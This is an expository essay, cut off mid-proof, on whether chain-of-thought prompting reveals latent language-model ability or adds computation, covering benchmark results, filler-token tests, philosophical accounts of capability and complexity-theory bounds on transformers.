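# Do better prompts reveal what a language model could already do, or add new computation?

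## A better prompt, a higher score, and four explanations

Large language models are programs that continue text. Given a question, a model produces an answer a small piece at a time. The quality of the answer depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on how the user words the question. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question they gave to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model. With the weights unchanged, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school maths problems.

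One explanation is that the model could do the sums all along, and its score on the plain question understated its ability. Another is that the added sentence caused the model to write out its working, and that writing it out did part of the calculation.

Companies now train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, whether or not the user asks for it. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning best practices*, says that telling these models to think step by step is unnecessary. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction on 198 PhD-level science questions. Compared with asking for a direct answer, it raised scores by between 4 and 14 points on average in models without built-in reasoning. It raised scores by about 3 points in two reasoning models and lowered them by about 3 in a third. Whether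 better prompts reveal existing ability or add computation is still an open question, because testers still decide how much a model may write before it answers and how many tries it gets.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. The network processes the tokens through a fixed stack of layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes this loop for lay readers. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In sampling, it draws tokens at random according to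 their probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers.

A prompt can contain only the question (zero-shot prompting) or begin with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to the solved examples. Its illustration has a solved problem about tennis balls, followed by a new one: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? When the tennis-ball example gave only its final answer, the model replied 27. When the example showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought.

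Writing those steps changes what the network can compute. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a model that must answer in one forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Each token it writes before the answer adds another pass. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each new pass can use the earlier tokens and the results the network computed at them.

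Writing down a result helps because, during a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose the model computes 23 − 20 = 3 near the top of the stack. Few layers remain in which to add the 6. If the model writes "3" as a token, the 3 enters again at the first layer, and every layer is available for the second sum. (A real model can handle numbers this small in one pass, so the apples stand in for longer problems.) For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through at some point. Complexity theory addresses how long the series must be.

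### Where a gain can come from

A higher score with unchanged weights has four possible explanations.

- Revealed ability: the model could already do the task, and the new prompt got it to use what it had.
- Added computation: the new method gave the model more processing steps, or more working space, before it had to answer.
- Supplied information: the prompt, its examples or feedback from outside contributed part of the answer.
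- Extra attempts: the model had more chances, and the tester kept the best or the most common answer.

Kojima and colleagues already mix them in their experiments. They tested both text-davinci-002 and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and varied more than the one sentence.

| Model | Method | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
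| text-davinci-002 | Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| PaLM 540B | Question only | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| PaLM 540B | "Let's think step by step" | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| PaLM 540B | Same sentence, most common answer of many samples | 89.0% | 70.1% |

Accuracy on MultiArith rose from 78.7% to 93.0% when the prompt included eight worked arithmetic problems, so the information they supplied is a plausible explanation. The choice of examples mattered, because when Kojima and colleagues instead used worked examples from a multiple-choice common-sense quiz, accuracy on MultiArith was only 27.0%, far below the 78.7% with no examples. PaLM's last increase, from 66.1% to 89.0%, came from extra attempts, each with its own chain of thought.

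The famous result is cleaner than either of these because the model had one attempt per question, with greedy decoding, and the prompt contained no examples. "Let's think step by step" hints at a method but contains no arithmetic. The main remaining explanations are revealed ability and added computation.

Some of the paper's smaller results bear on the choice between these explanations. The added sentence had to prompt reasoning. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5% on MultiArith, while "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no added sentence. The benefit also depended on the task. On two sets of easier, one-step sums, scores rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a later meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found the same pattern, with strong benefits mainly in maths and logic. If the sentence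 had merely made the model more careful, it should have helped with one-step questions too, where there was plenty of room for improvement. This favours added computation only mildly, because a model with an unused habit of working through problems in steps would also improve mostly on problems that have steps.

The explanations also don't exclude one another. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed the network's internal activity instead of the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into separate features, to find features that were stronger or weaker when the prompt asked for reasoning. They then strengthened one such feature, only when the model produced its first token. Under a prompt that asked for a direct answer, this raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small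 open model from Meta, from 24.5% to 73.3%. The prompt contained no instruction to reason and no worked example, so the gain looks like a clear case of revealed ability. But the average answer also grew from 17 tokens to 83. The model could already reason step by step, and doing so also gave it about 66 more forward passes per answer.

### The apples without the words

One way to distinguish between the explanations is to keep the extra tokens but remove their content, by replacing "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" with a row of dots of similar length. Researchers call these dots filler tokens.

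Revealed ability makes two predictions, depending on which ability the prompt revealed. If the model could already get from the question to 9 without writing out steps and only needed a cue, it should still answer 9 with or without dots after the cue. If it instead had the skill of working out a sum in written steps, the dots remove those steps and the answer should go back to 27.

Added computation can also be either parallel or sequential. Dots give the network more positions at which to compute, and the answer can use the results, so dots may still help with a problem whose parts can be worked out in parallel. But a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result, such as the 3 in the apple problem, back to the network's first layer. The addition in that problem has to wait for the subtraction, so dots should help little if the difficulty is the number of consecutive steps.

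If the prompt raises the score by supplying information, the effect of replacing the model's own words with dots depends on where that information is. A hint in the instructions stays in place, so its share of the gain should remain. Worked examples are harder to interpret, because a tester who wants dots from the model will normally put dots in the examples too. That removes the tennis-ball solution from the prompt along with the model's apple solution. The score could fall just because the example solution is gone, even if the model's own writing had never mattered.

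The change should leave the extra attempts in place, because the model can still try ten times with dots. How much they help depends on whether 9 appears often enough among the direct answers to win a vote. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) sampled ten answers from PaLM-2 Large without asking for reasoning and took the most common one. This scored 40.6% on GSM8K, against 34.8% for a single greedy answer. They attribute the small gain to the model's strong tendency to answer at once, which leaves little variety among the samples.

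Wei and colleagues ran an early version of the dots test on PaLM and another large Google model, LaMDA. Scores were about the same as for direct answers, so they concluded that extra computation by itself did not explain the success of chain of thought. That conclusion holds for working space in those models, but not for the other half of the added-computation explanation, because the dots gave the models no written intermediate result, such as a 3, to build on. Working space can also matter, at least in later models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that meaningless filler raised the open model DeepSeek V3's score from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

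### Already reasoners, or users of a scratchpad

Kojima and colleagues leaned towards the view that prompts reveal existing ability, as their title suggests, and wrote of knowledge "hidden inside LLMs". Holtzman and Tan (2025) use similar language in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, saying that prompting "first unlocked" nearly every major capability of these models.

Wang and Zhou have stronger evidence for this view. They gave models a plain question, started an answer with each of the ten likeliest first tokens, and continued each one with greedy decoding. Some of the ten answers contained a chain of thought, although the prompt hadn't requested one. The models also tended to be more confident in the final answer when a chain came before it, so Wang and Zhou used confidence to choose among the ten. PaLM-2 Large reached 63.2% on GSM8K with this method, close to the 67.8% of a version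 further trained to follow instructions. They concluded that models "inherently possess reasoning capabilities" for many tasks and that prompts mostly bring out those capabilities. Their method does include extra attempts, but voting over ten ordinary samples improved the score far less. On complex artificial tasks, however, such chains were less common, and worked examples seemed to teach the model how to proceed.

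*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on the same side. It tests hybrids in which a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, writes the solution, while signals from a reasoning model are used to steer it at certain points towards steps such as checking a result. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on maths tests. When it had been trained to imitate another model's written solutions, they recovered 11%. So "already a reasoner" may fairly describe a model before reinforcement learning, but it may not explain what imitation adds.

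Nye and colleagues, by contrast, valued the intermediate text, which they called a "scratchpad", because it lets a model compute for longer and store results to read back. A model with 137 billion weights, shown four examples, evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% of the time with a scratchpad. William Merrill, who studies the theoretical limits of transformers, told Quanta Magazine that they are "quite weak" when the user expects an immediate answer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that require a model to think out loud from tasks on which it only tends to, and they argue that hard enough tasks require it.

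Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Wang and Zhou ask whether a model needs prompting or further training before it will reason, while Nye and colleagues ask whether writing out the steps contributes to the computation. A model could have learned the method of long addition in its initial training and still be unable to add two 20-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Whether it "could already" add them depends on what counts as an ability, and philosophical accounts of ability differ.

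The answer matters for safety rules that require extra safeguards once a model's ability reaches a threshold. A model tested with a poor prompt or a small token allowance can score below the threshold and avoid those safeguards, even though users will later push it past the threshold. The answer also matters for comparing models, since one may score higher because its testers chose a better prompt or paid for more tokens.

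## What it means to say a model has a capability

Most people can add two 20-digit numbers on paper, but few can do it in their heads. Linguists and philosophers have long tried to distinguish an ability from the conditions in which someone uses it, and researchers now apply this work to language models.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Performance can also overstate competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. To avoid saying what a model "knows", they define competence as a system's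 computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, proposed that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. To test whether a model has learned English verb agreement, for example, a researcher can ask it which word should follow "The keys to the cabinet", or give it only those words and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Hu and Levy compared these methods in four experiments on six models. Measuring the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best scores, and the two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from next-word prediction. A model that answers a grammar question incorrectly may therefore still have learned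 the grammar.

Their proposal is less helpful for arithmetic. When a model with greedy decoding answers 27 to the cafeteria problem, 27 is the answer it gave the highest probability at that point, so the probabilities and the prompted answer agree. But the model also assigns probabilities to longer texts, including some that work through 23 − 20 = 3 and end in 9. Its probabilities therefore support both answers, and the tester still has to decide whether the longer texts count as evidence that the model can solve the problem.

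The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. People can recover from a slip in grammar if they get more time, but Katzir argues that "further time and resources are of no use" to a model, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy take his argument to be that the weights and the preceding text completely determine the next-word probabilities. That is true of a single forward pass, but more time can still help, because a chain of thought changes the preceding text. Kojima and colleagues measured large gains from doing this.

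Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a high score lacks competence, but they tend to take a low score at face value. In one study, people beat language models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

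Besides unfamiliar instructions, misleading failures can also occur when memorised answers interfere with a general method the network has learned, or when a model has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf compare this last case to a student who fails to solve a maths problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. They also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

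Millière and Rathkopf call this a latent competence that the model expresses only when it has enough computation. But the extra repetitions are also a clear case of added computation, since the model wrote no intermediate text and got no new information. Both descriptions fit because Millière and Rathkopf define competence relative to ideal conditions, which include sufficient computation. The example therefore can't show that revealed ability is a better explanation than added computation.

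### Harding and Sharadin's account

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), is the most detailed attempt to define a model's abilities. To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, for example, testers first decide what counts as adding and as success. Each pair of numbers is a query, and for 23 and 34 the model succeeds if it outputs 57. A prompt turns the query into "What is 23 + 34?", software splits that text into tokens, and a sampling method picks the output from the network's scores. Harding and Sharadin call the prompt, the tokenization and the sampling method background conditions. They compare them to the lighting when a man tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries, since he can make mistakes in poor light without having lost his ability.

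A model has a capability only if it succeeds reliably over a range of queries. One correct answer isn't enough. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability. Whatever a real model writes, UNIFORM has a tiny chance of writing the same thing. If a single success proved a capability, UNIFORM could do anything that any language model can do.

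These points lead to what they call the orthodox definition, which they believe most practitioners assume. Under this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, so a failure under one prompt proves little because another prompt may work.

Harding and Sharadin think that even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or the forgeries may happen to be the ones in worse condition. Similarly, a model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will give the right answer without adding. They cite BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which those shortcuts fail.

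Their own definition adds a condition. A model has an ability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task, and they offer a test with two parts:

- The output changes when the tester makes a relevant change to the input. If 23 becomes 24, the answer should no longer be 57.
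- The output stays the same when the tester makes an irrelevant change. If "+" becomes "plus", the answer should still be 57.

A model told to output 57 fails the first part, and one told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to output 57. A model that passes both parts but gives a wrong answer has tried and failed. To evaluate a model, the tester runs the queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. If few attempts remain, the evidence is weak. Harding and Sharadin accept that no test of behaviour can distinguish two processes that always behave alike, and that testers may sometimes have to examine the network's internals.

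### Does a chain of thought leave the capability unchanged?

Harding and Sharadin list chain-of-thought prompts among the methods that change how testers elicit a capability without changing the capability itself. The list also includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. They later distinguish the two methods by their effects. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it try less often, and a jailbreak gets it to try again. Worked examples in a prompt also help partly by getting the model to try the right task. They write that a chain of thought raises the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, but doesn't affect whether it tries.

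That distinction supports the added-computation view more than their first description suggests. When text-davinci-002 failed most MultiArith questions without a chain of thought, it was presumably trying in their sense, since its answers would have varied with the numbers in the questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" made many more of those attempts succeed, as one would expect if the model had been failing for lack of processing steps and the prompt gave it more.

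Their statement that the capability didn't change is still correct under their definition. A model has a capability if there are good conditions under which it performs the task, and whether such conditions exist doesn't depend on which prompt a tester uses. But the statement would be just as correct if the whole gain came from extra forward passes. It doesn't explain the gain, so it isn't evidence against added computation.

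A chain of thought can also raise a score without establishing any ability. Even with "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-002 got most GSM8K questions wrong, so it did not succeed reliably. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from ordering problems, in which a model must combine comparisons (if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C). A chain of thought helped models do well on a wider range of these problems, but they still failed many. By the paper's standard, a model is competent only if it succeeds across the whole family of problems, so a better score on some of them isn't enough.

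### The weights or the whole system

Harding and Sharadin's conclusion also depends on what they count as the model. They identify the model with its core function, which is what the network computes in one forward pass. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt and the loop that generates longer text.

A chain of thought takes many runs of the core function, because each run produces only one token. If we judge the function by what it can do in a single run, the other runs are added computation. Harding and Sharadin instead allow as many runs as the background conditions permit, and they credit the result to the function.

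Harding and Sharadin defend this boundary with the rule of thumb that if testers keep a feature fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. Prompts and sampling methods vary from test to test, so they stay outside. The exception is complex scaffolding, which is software that links many calls to a model. Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to treat such scaffolding as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model.

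Because of this exception, two similar cases can be classified differently. Suppose a sentence in the prompt causes a model to write 1,000 tokens of working and solve a problem. Now suppose a program instead calls the model 20 times, for 50 tokens each, and passes the notes along. The weights and the number of written tokens are the same, but the first success reveals an ability of the original model, while the second may belong to a new model. Harding and Sharadin say the boundary is largely a convention, to be judged by how useful it is for evaluation, which would make the choice between "revealed" and "added" partly a convention too.

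van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, raise the same choice for models that work with tools and stored notes. An ability that a bare model lacks, they write, may arise at the level of the system. They refer to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's cognitive system if the person reliably consults it. A chain of thought resembles such a notebook, with the difference that the model writes all of it during the task. The options compare as follows.

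| What has the ability | What may help it | Reading of the gain from "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing beyond the question | Added computation: a single pass still fails |
| The weights, under the best conditions | Any prompt, sampling method or token allowance | Revealed ability: good conditions existed all along |
| The whole system | Prompt, token allowance and software are parts of it | The new system has an ability that the old one lacked |

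Someone who wants to know how a product will behave would naturally assess the whole system. The weights matter more to someone worried about what others could get a model to do after its release, since anyone who has the weights can change the rest of the system. Light further training is a borderline case. Harding and Sharadin hold that it produces a different model, but that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

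### One transformer that can compute anything

The orthodox definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, and a mathematical result suggests that this is far too broad. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can. They showed that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function *f* if given the right finite prompt *p*. For every input *x*, the text it generates after *p* and *x* contains *f*(*x*). The same prompt works for all inputs, of which there can be infinitely many, so it can't simply list the answers.

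In the proof, the prompt is a program. Each instruction moves left or right along one of two tapes of 0s and 1s, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halts. The transformer follows the program and records each step in its chain of thought. It has no tape, so it works out what a cell contains by looking back at the steps it has recorded. A program that checks whether the brackets in a text are balanced needs only a few dozen instructions. If a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) needs *t* steps for a task, the transformer needs at most a constant multiple of *t* log *t* written steps.

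On the orthodox definition, this one transformer is therefore able to do every computable task, from adding to playing perfect chess. Harding and Sharadin's extra condition doesn't clearly prevent this. It excludes prompts that contain the answer, because the output then doesn't change with the question. But if the prompt contains a program for addition, the output changes with the question as it should. A critic might reply that the model is really executing a program, since a different program would change its output. But this reply would also rule out ordinary instructions, since an ordinary model's output changes when "add" becomes "multiply" in the prompt.

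Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer for the proof, so the theorem alone is not evidence about commercial models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) studied a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine, to 2,027 simple rules for replacing symbols, then found a single prompt with which Gemini applied every rule correctly. To achieve universal computation, they also used a modified decoding loop that lets the text grow without limit while the model reads it a small piece at a time.

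Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same with a Llama 4 model and a set of 1,857 rules. They also tested untrained networks with random weights, training only a separate encoder to translate the symbols into the network's inputs and a decoder to translate its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks could apply all the rules too. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", which is how easily a user can find a suitable prompt, rather than giving the model its computational power. They argue that trained models fail at reasoning tasks because nobody has found the right prompt, not because the models have an inherent computational limit.

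This takes the revealed-ability view about as far as it can go. If a network with random weights can already do everything, every successful prompt reveals an ability, and saying so no longer helps explain why one prompt works and another doesn't. It also obscures where the content came from. Nobody chose the random weights with the 1,857 rules in mind, so anything specific to those rules must have come from the trained encoder and decoder.

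### Limits that make the definition useful again

An obvious repair is to limit the length of the prompt. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that are made of ordinary tokens and grow at most polynomially with the length of the answers. They proved that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with such prompts. Roughly, this is because a long list of questions has more possible sets of answers than there are prompts of limited length. Prompts much shorter than the task usually add little. When prompts are much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to every question of the same length.

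This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, who put no such limit on their prompts. It also doesn't fully answer the objection. A length limit excludes prompts that work as answer keys for arbitrary tasks, but many useful tasks have short programs, and the few dozen instructions for checking brackets would fit within any sensible limit. The difficulty of finding a prompt may matter more than its length. Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Lewandowski and colleagues found their Llama prompt through an automated search guided by feedback about which rules the model was still getting wrong, so some of the credit for the result belongs to that search.

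Another fix is to ask whether the prompt or the model supplies the method. The prompts in the proof by Qiu and colleagues contain a complete algorithm, so they show that the transformer can follow programs, but not that it could have added numbers without being told how. "Let's think step by step" leaves the arithmetic to the model, and eight worked examples fall in between. Harding and Sharadin likewise separate what a model can do from what a user can do with the model, and an expert who writes an algorithm into the prompt has mainly shown the second.

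They also mention a possible amendment to their definition that would help here. Under it, a model can do a task if some other action is practically available to it and trying that action would typically get the task done. They measure how available an action is to a language model by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as doing it. Writing out the steps of a sum could be such an action. Wang and Zhou found chains of thought without requesting any, which suggests that the action was fairly available to their models. A network with random weights would almost never write out such steps.

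A claim about capability also needs to state how many steps the model may write. Qiu and colleagues' result depends entirely on written steps, and they cite an earlier proof that transformers without a chain of thought can't compute parity, which is whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s. "The model can add 20-digit numbers" would become "the model can add 20-digit numbers if it may write 500 tokens first", which someone can test and compare with the same claim for no tokens.

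Harding and Sharadin could reply that a tight token limit only masks an ability. They say this about a perfect content filter, which stops every harmful output from reaching the user. In their view, the model keeps its general ability and lacks it only in that deployment. The comparison is imperfect because the filter removes an answer the model has already computed. If a problem needs written steps, a model that isn't allowed to write them never computes the answer.

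## What theory proves about answering with and without extra tokens

Whether a problem needs written steps is partly a mathematical question. Complexity theorists study how the time, memory or hardware needed to solve a problem grows with the length *n* of its input. Several groups have used these methods to compare transformers that must answer immediately with ones that can write extra tokens first.

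### Why a forward pass has limited depth

Each layer uses the output of the layer below, so a forward pass can do a huge number of operations in parallel but only a few in series per layer. A longer prompt adds positions but no layers. If the number of steps that must be done in order keeps growing with the input, a fixed number of layers will eventually be too few, unless some shortcut does many of the steps together.

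To prove such limits, researchers translate the transformer into a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the circuit's running time when the gates work in parallel. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the usual argument, in which one builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins these circuits together. Because the number of layers doesn't change with the input, neither does the depth of the whole circuit.

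The results below use four classes of problems:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially (as *n*², say, but not as 2ⁿ). Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. They can count, and they can add or multiply long numbers.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow as the logarithm of *n*, with at most two inputs per gate.
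- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*, enough for a few counters or bookmarks in the input.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists generally believe that all four differ, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

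Transformers that answer without extra tokens and store each number with about log *n* bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. With a constant number of bits, they are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

### How much the written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how this limit changes when a transformer can generate extra tokens before answering.

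| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, a limit that later work lowered to TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one read-through, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

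Behind the table is a general comparison with ordinary computers. Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those that some transformer can solve with about *t* written steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

For the first half, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine and writes one token per machine step. Like Qiu and colleagues' transformer, it reconstructs the tape from its own record. The second half sets an upper limit on what the tokens make possible. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, so a computer imitating the transformer has to work through every pair of tokens, and the number of pairs grows as the square of the length.

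*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that log *n* steps add so little because a circuit can try every possible chain of thought at once. If a transformer writes ten tokens, each of them 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. Each branch of the circuit assumes one chain, checks whether the transformer would have written it, and passes on its answer if so. With log *n* tokens, the number of branches is polynomial in *n*, so the circuit stays within TC⁰. The same method doesn't work for *n* tokens, because it would need 2ⁿ branches, far too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

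### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two at a time, *n* times. The task is to give the final order. With *n* = 4, for example, the swaps might be of the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 4.

A model allowed to write extra tokens can record the order after each swap: BACDE, BECDA, CEBDA, CEDBA. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap. The network finds the latest order and the next swap, applies the swap and writes the result. This takes the same few layers for the thousandth swap as for the first. The model writes *n* orders, so this belongs in the linear row of the table. The proof that some set of weights can do this relies on no unproved assumption.

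A model that must answer at once has to get from ABCDE to CEDBA within its layers. Some layers can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement and, at the same time, the last two into another. The next layers then merge the results. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds instead of 1,000 separate steps. But the number of rounds still grows with *n*, while the number of layers is fixed.

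Some similar tasks have a better shortcut. To work out whether a coin shows heads after *n* flips, it's enough to count the flips, which TC⁰ circuits can do. Swaps are harder because their order matters. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for three or four cups, but the difficulty starts at five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that rearranging five items is NC¹-complete, meaning that constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into a question about such rearrangements. If constant-depth circuits could also answer these questions, they could solve everything in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

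So the claim that no transformer of fixed depth can answer at once for every *n* depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, as Li and colleagues state in their theorem. If someone proved the two classes equal, this argument for the claim would collapse, while the result about writing down the order would stand. (Li and colleagues allow any rearrangement at each step, but four swaps are enough to produce any order of five cups, so the difficulty is the same.)

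Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote down the partial results did well. A third group received the partial results as extra labels during training but didn't write them down and read them back, and these models didn't solve the task well either. The third group helps separate two benefits of written steps, because it had more to learn from but not the extra computation.

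*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar limit for following a chain of links. A transformer is given the links of two separate chains and one item, and must find the end of the chain that contains the item. Without written steps, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can do this for chains of every length, again assuming that TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

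*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gives a result that doesn't depend on such conjectures. The task is a series of lookups in which each result helps decide what to look up next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, starting with the last one needed. Each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions, so what the network computes at the last table can't depend on which entry will be needed. The paper proves that a network with *L* layers needs a width that grows as a power of *n* to do *L* such lookups. A one-layer network can stay small if it writes down each result.

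A small network with *L* + 1 layers can also do the task without writing anything, so here one more layer replaces all the written steps. The proved limit is very weak at realistic sizes. For two layers, it excludes only networks whose number of attention heads, head size and bits of precision multiply to at most *n* to the power 1/256. That is about 1.06 for a prompt of a million tokens, and every real network is far above it.

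### Slightly more steps, strictly more problems

The table compares very different budgets. It doesn't establish whether *n*² written steps allow more than *n* steps do, or whether *n*^1.01 steps do. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, answered both questions. They proved that, for any reasonable budget *r*(*n*) of at least *n* steps and any ε above zero,

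CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)^(1+ε)).

The symbol means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. So with about *n*^1.01 steps, transformers can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with about *n*.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that a Turing machine with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison gives a weaker version of this result for transformers. A Turing machine can solve anything in CoT(*n*) in at most about *n*³ steps, and strictly more problems in *n*⁹ steps. A transformer can solve those problems too with about *n*⁹ tokens, so CoT(*n*⁹) is strictly larger than CoT(*n*). The proof doesn't settle whether any number of tokens between *n* and *n*⁹ would also be enough to solve more problems.

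Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input with blanks. They assume, for contradiction, that any problem a transformer can solve in *n*² steps can also be solved by some transformer in *n* steps. If a transformer can solve a problem in *n*³ steps, it has a million steps for an input of 100 tokens. Adding 1,000 blanks makes the input roughly 1,000 tokens long but leaves the work at about a million steps, which is the square of 1,000. By the assumption, some other transformer can solve the padded problem in about 1,000 steps.

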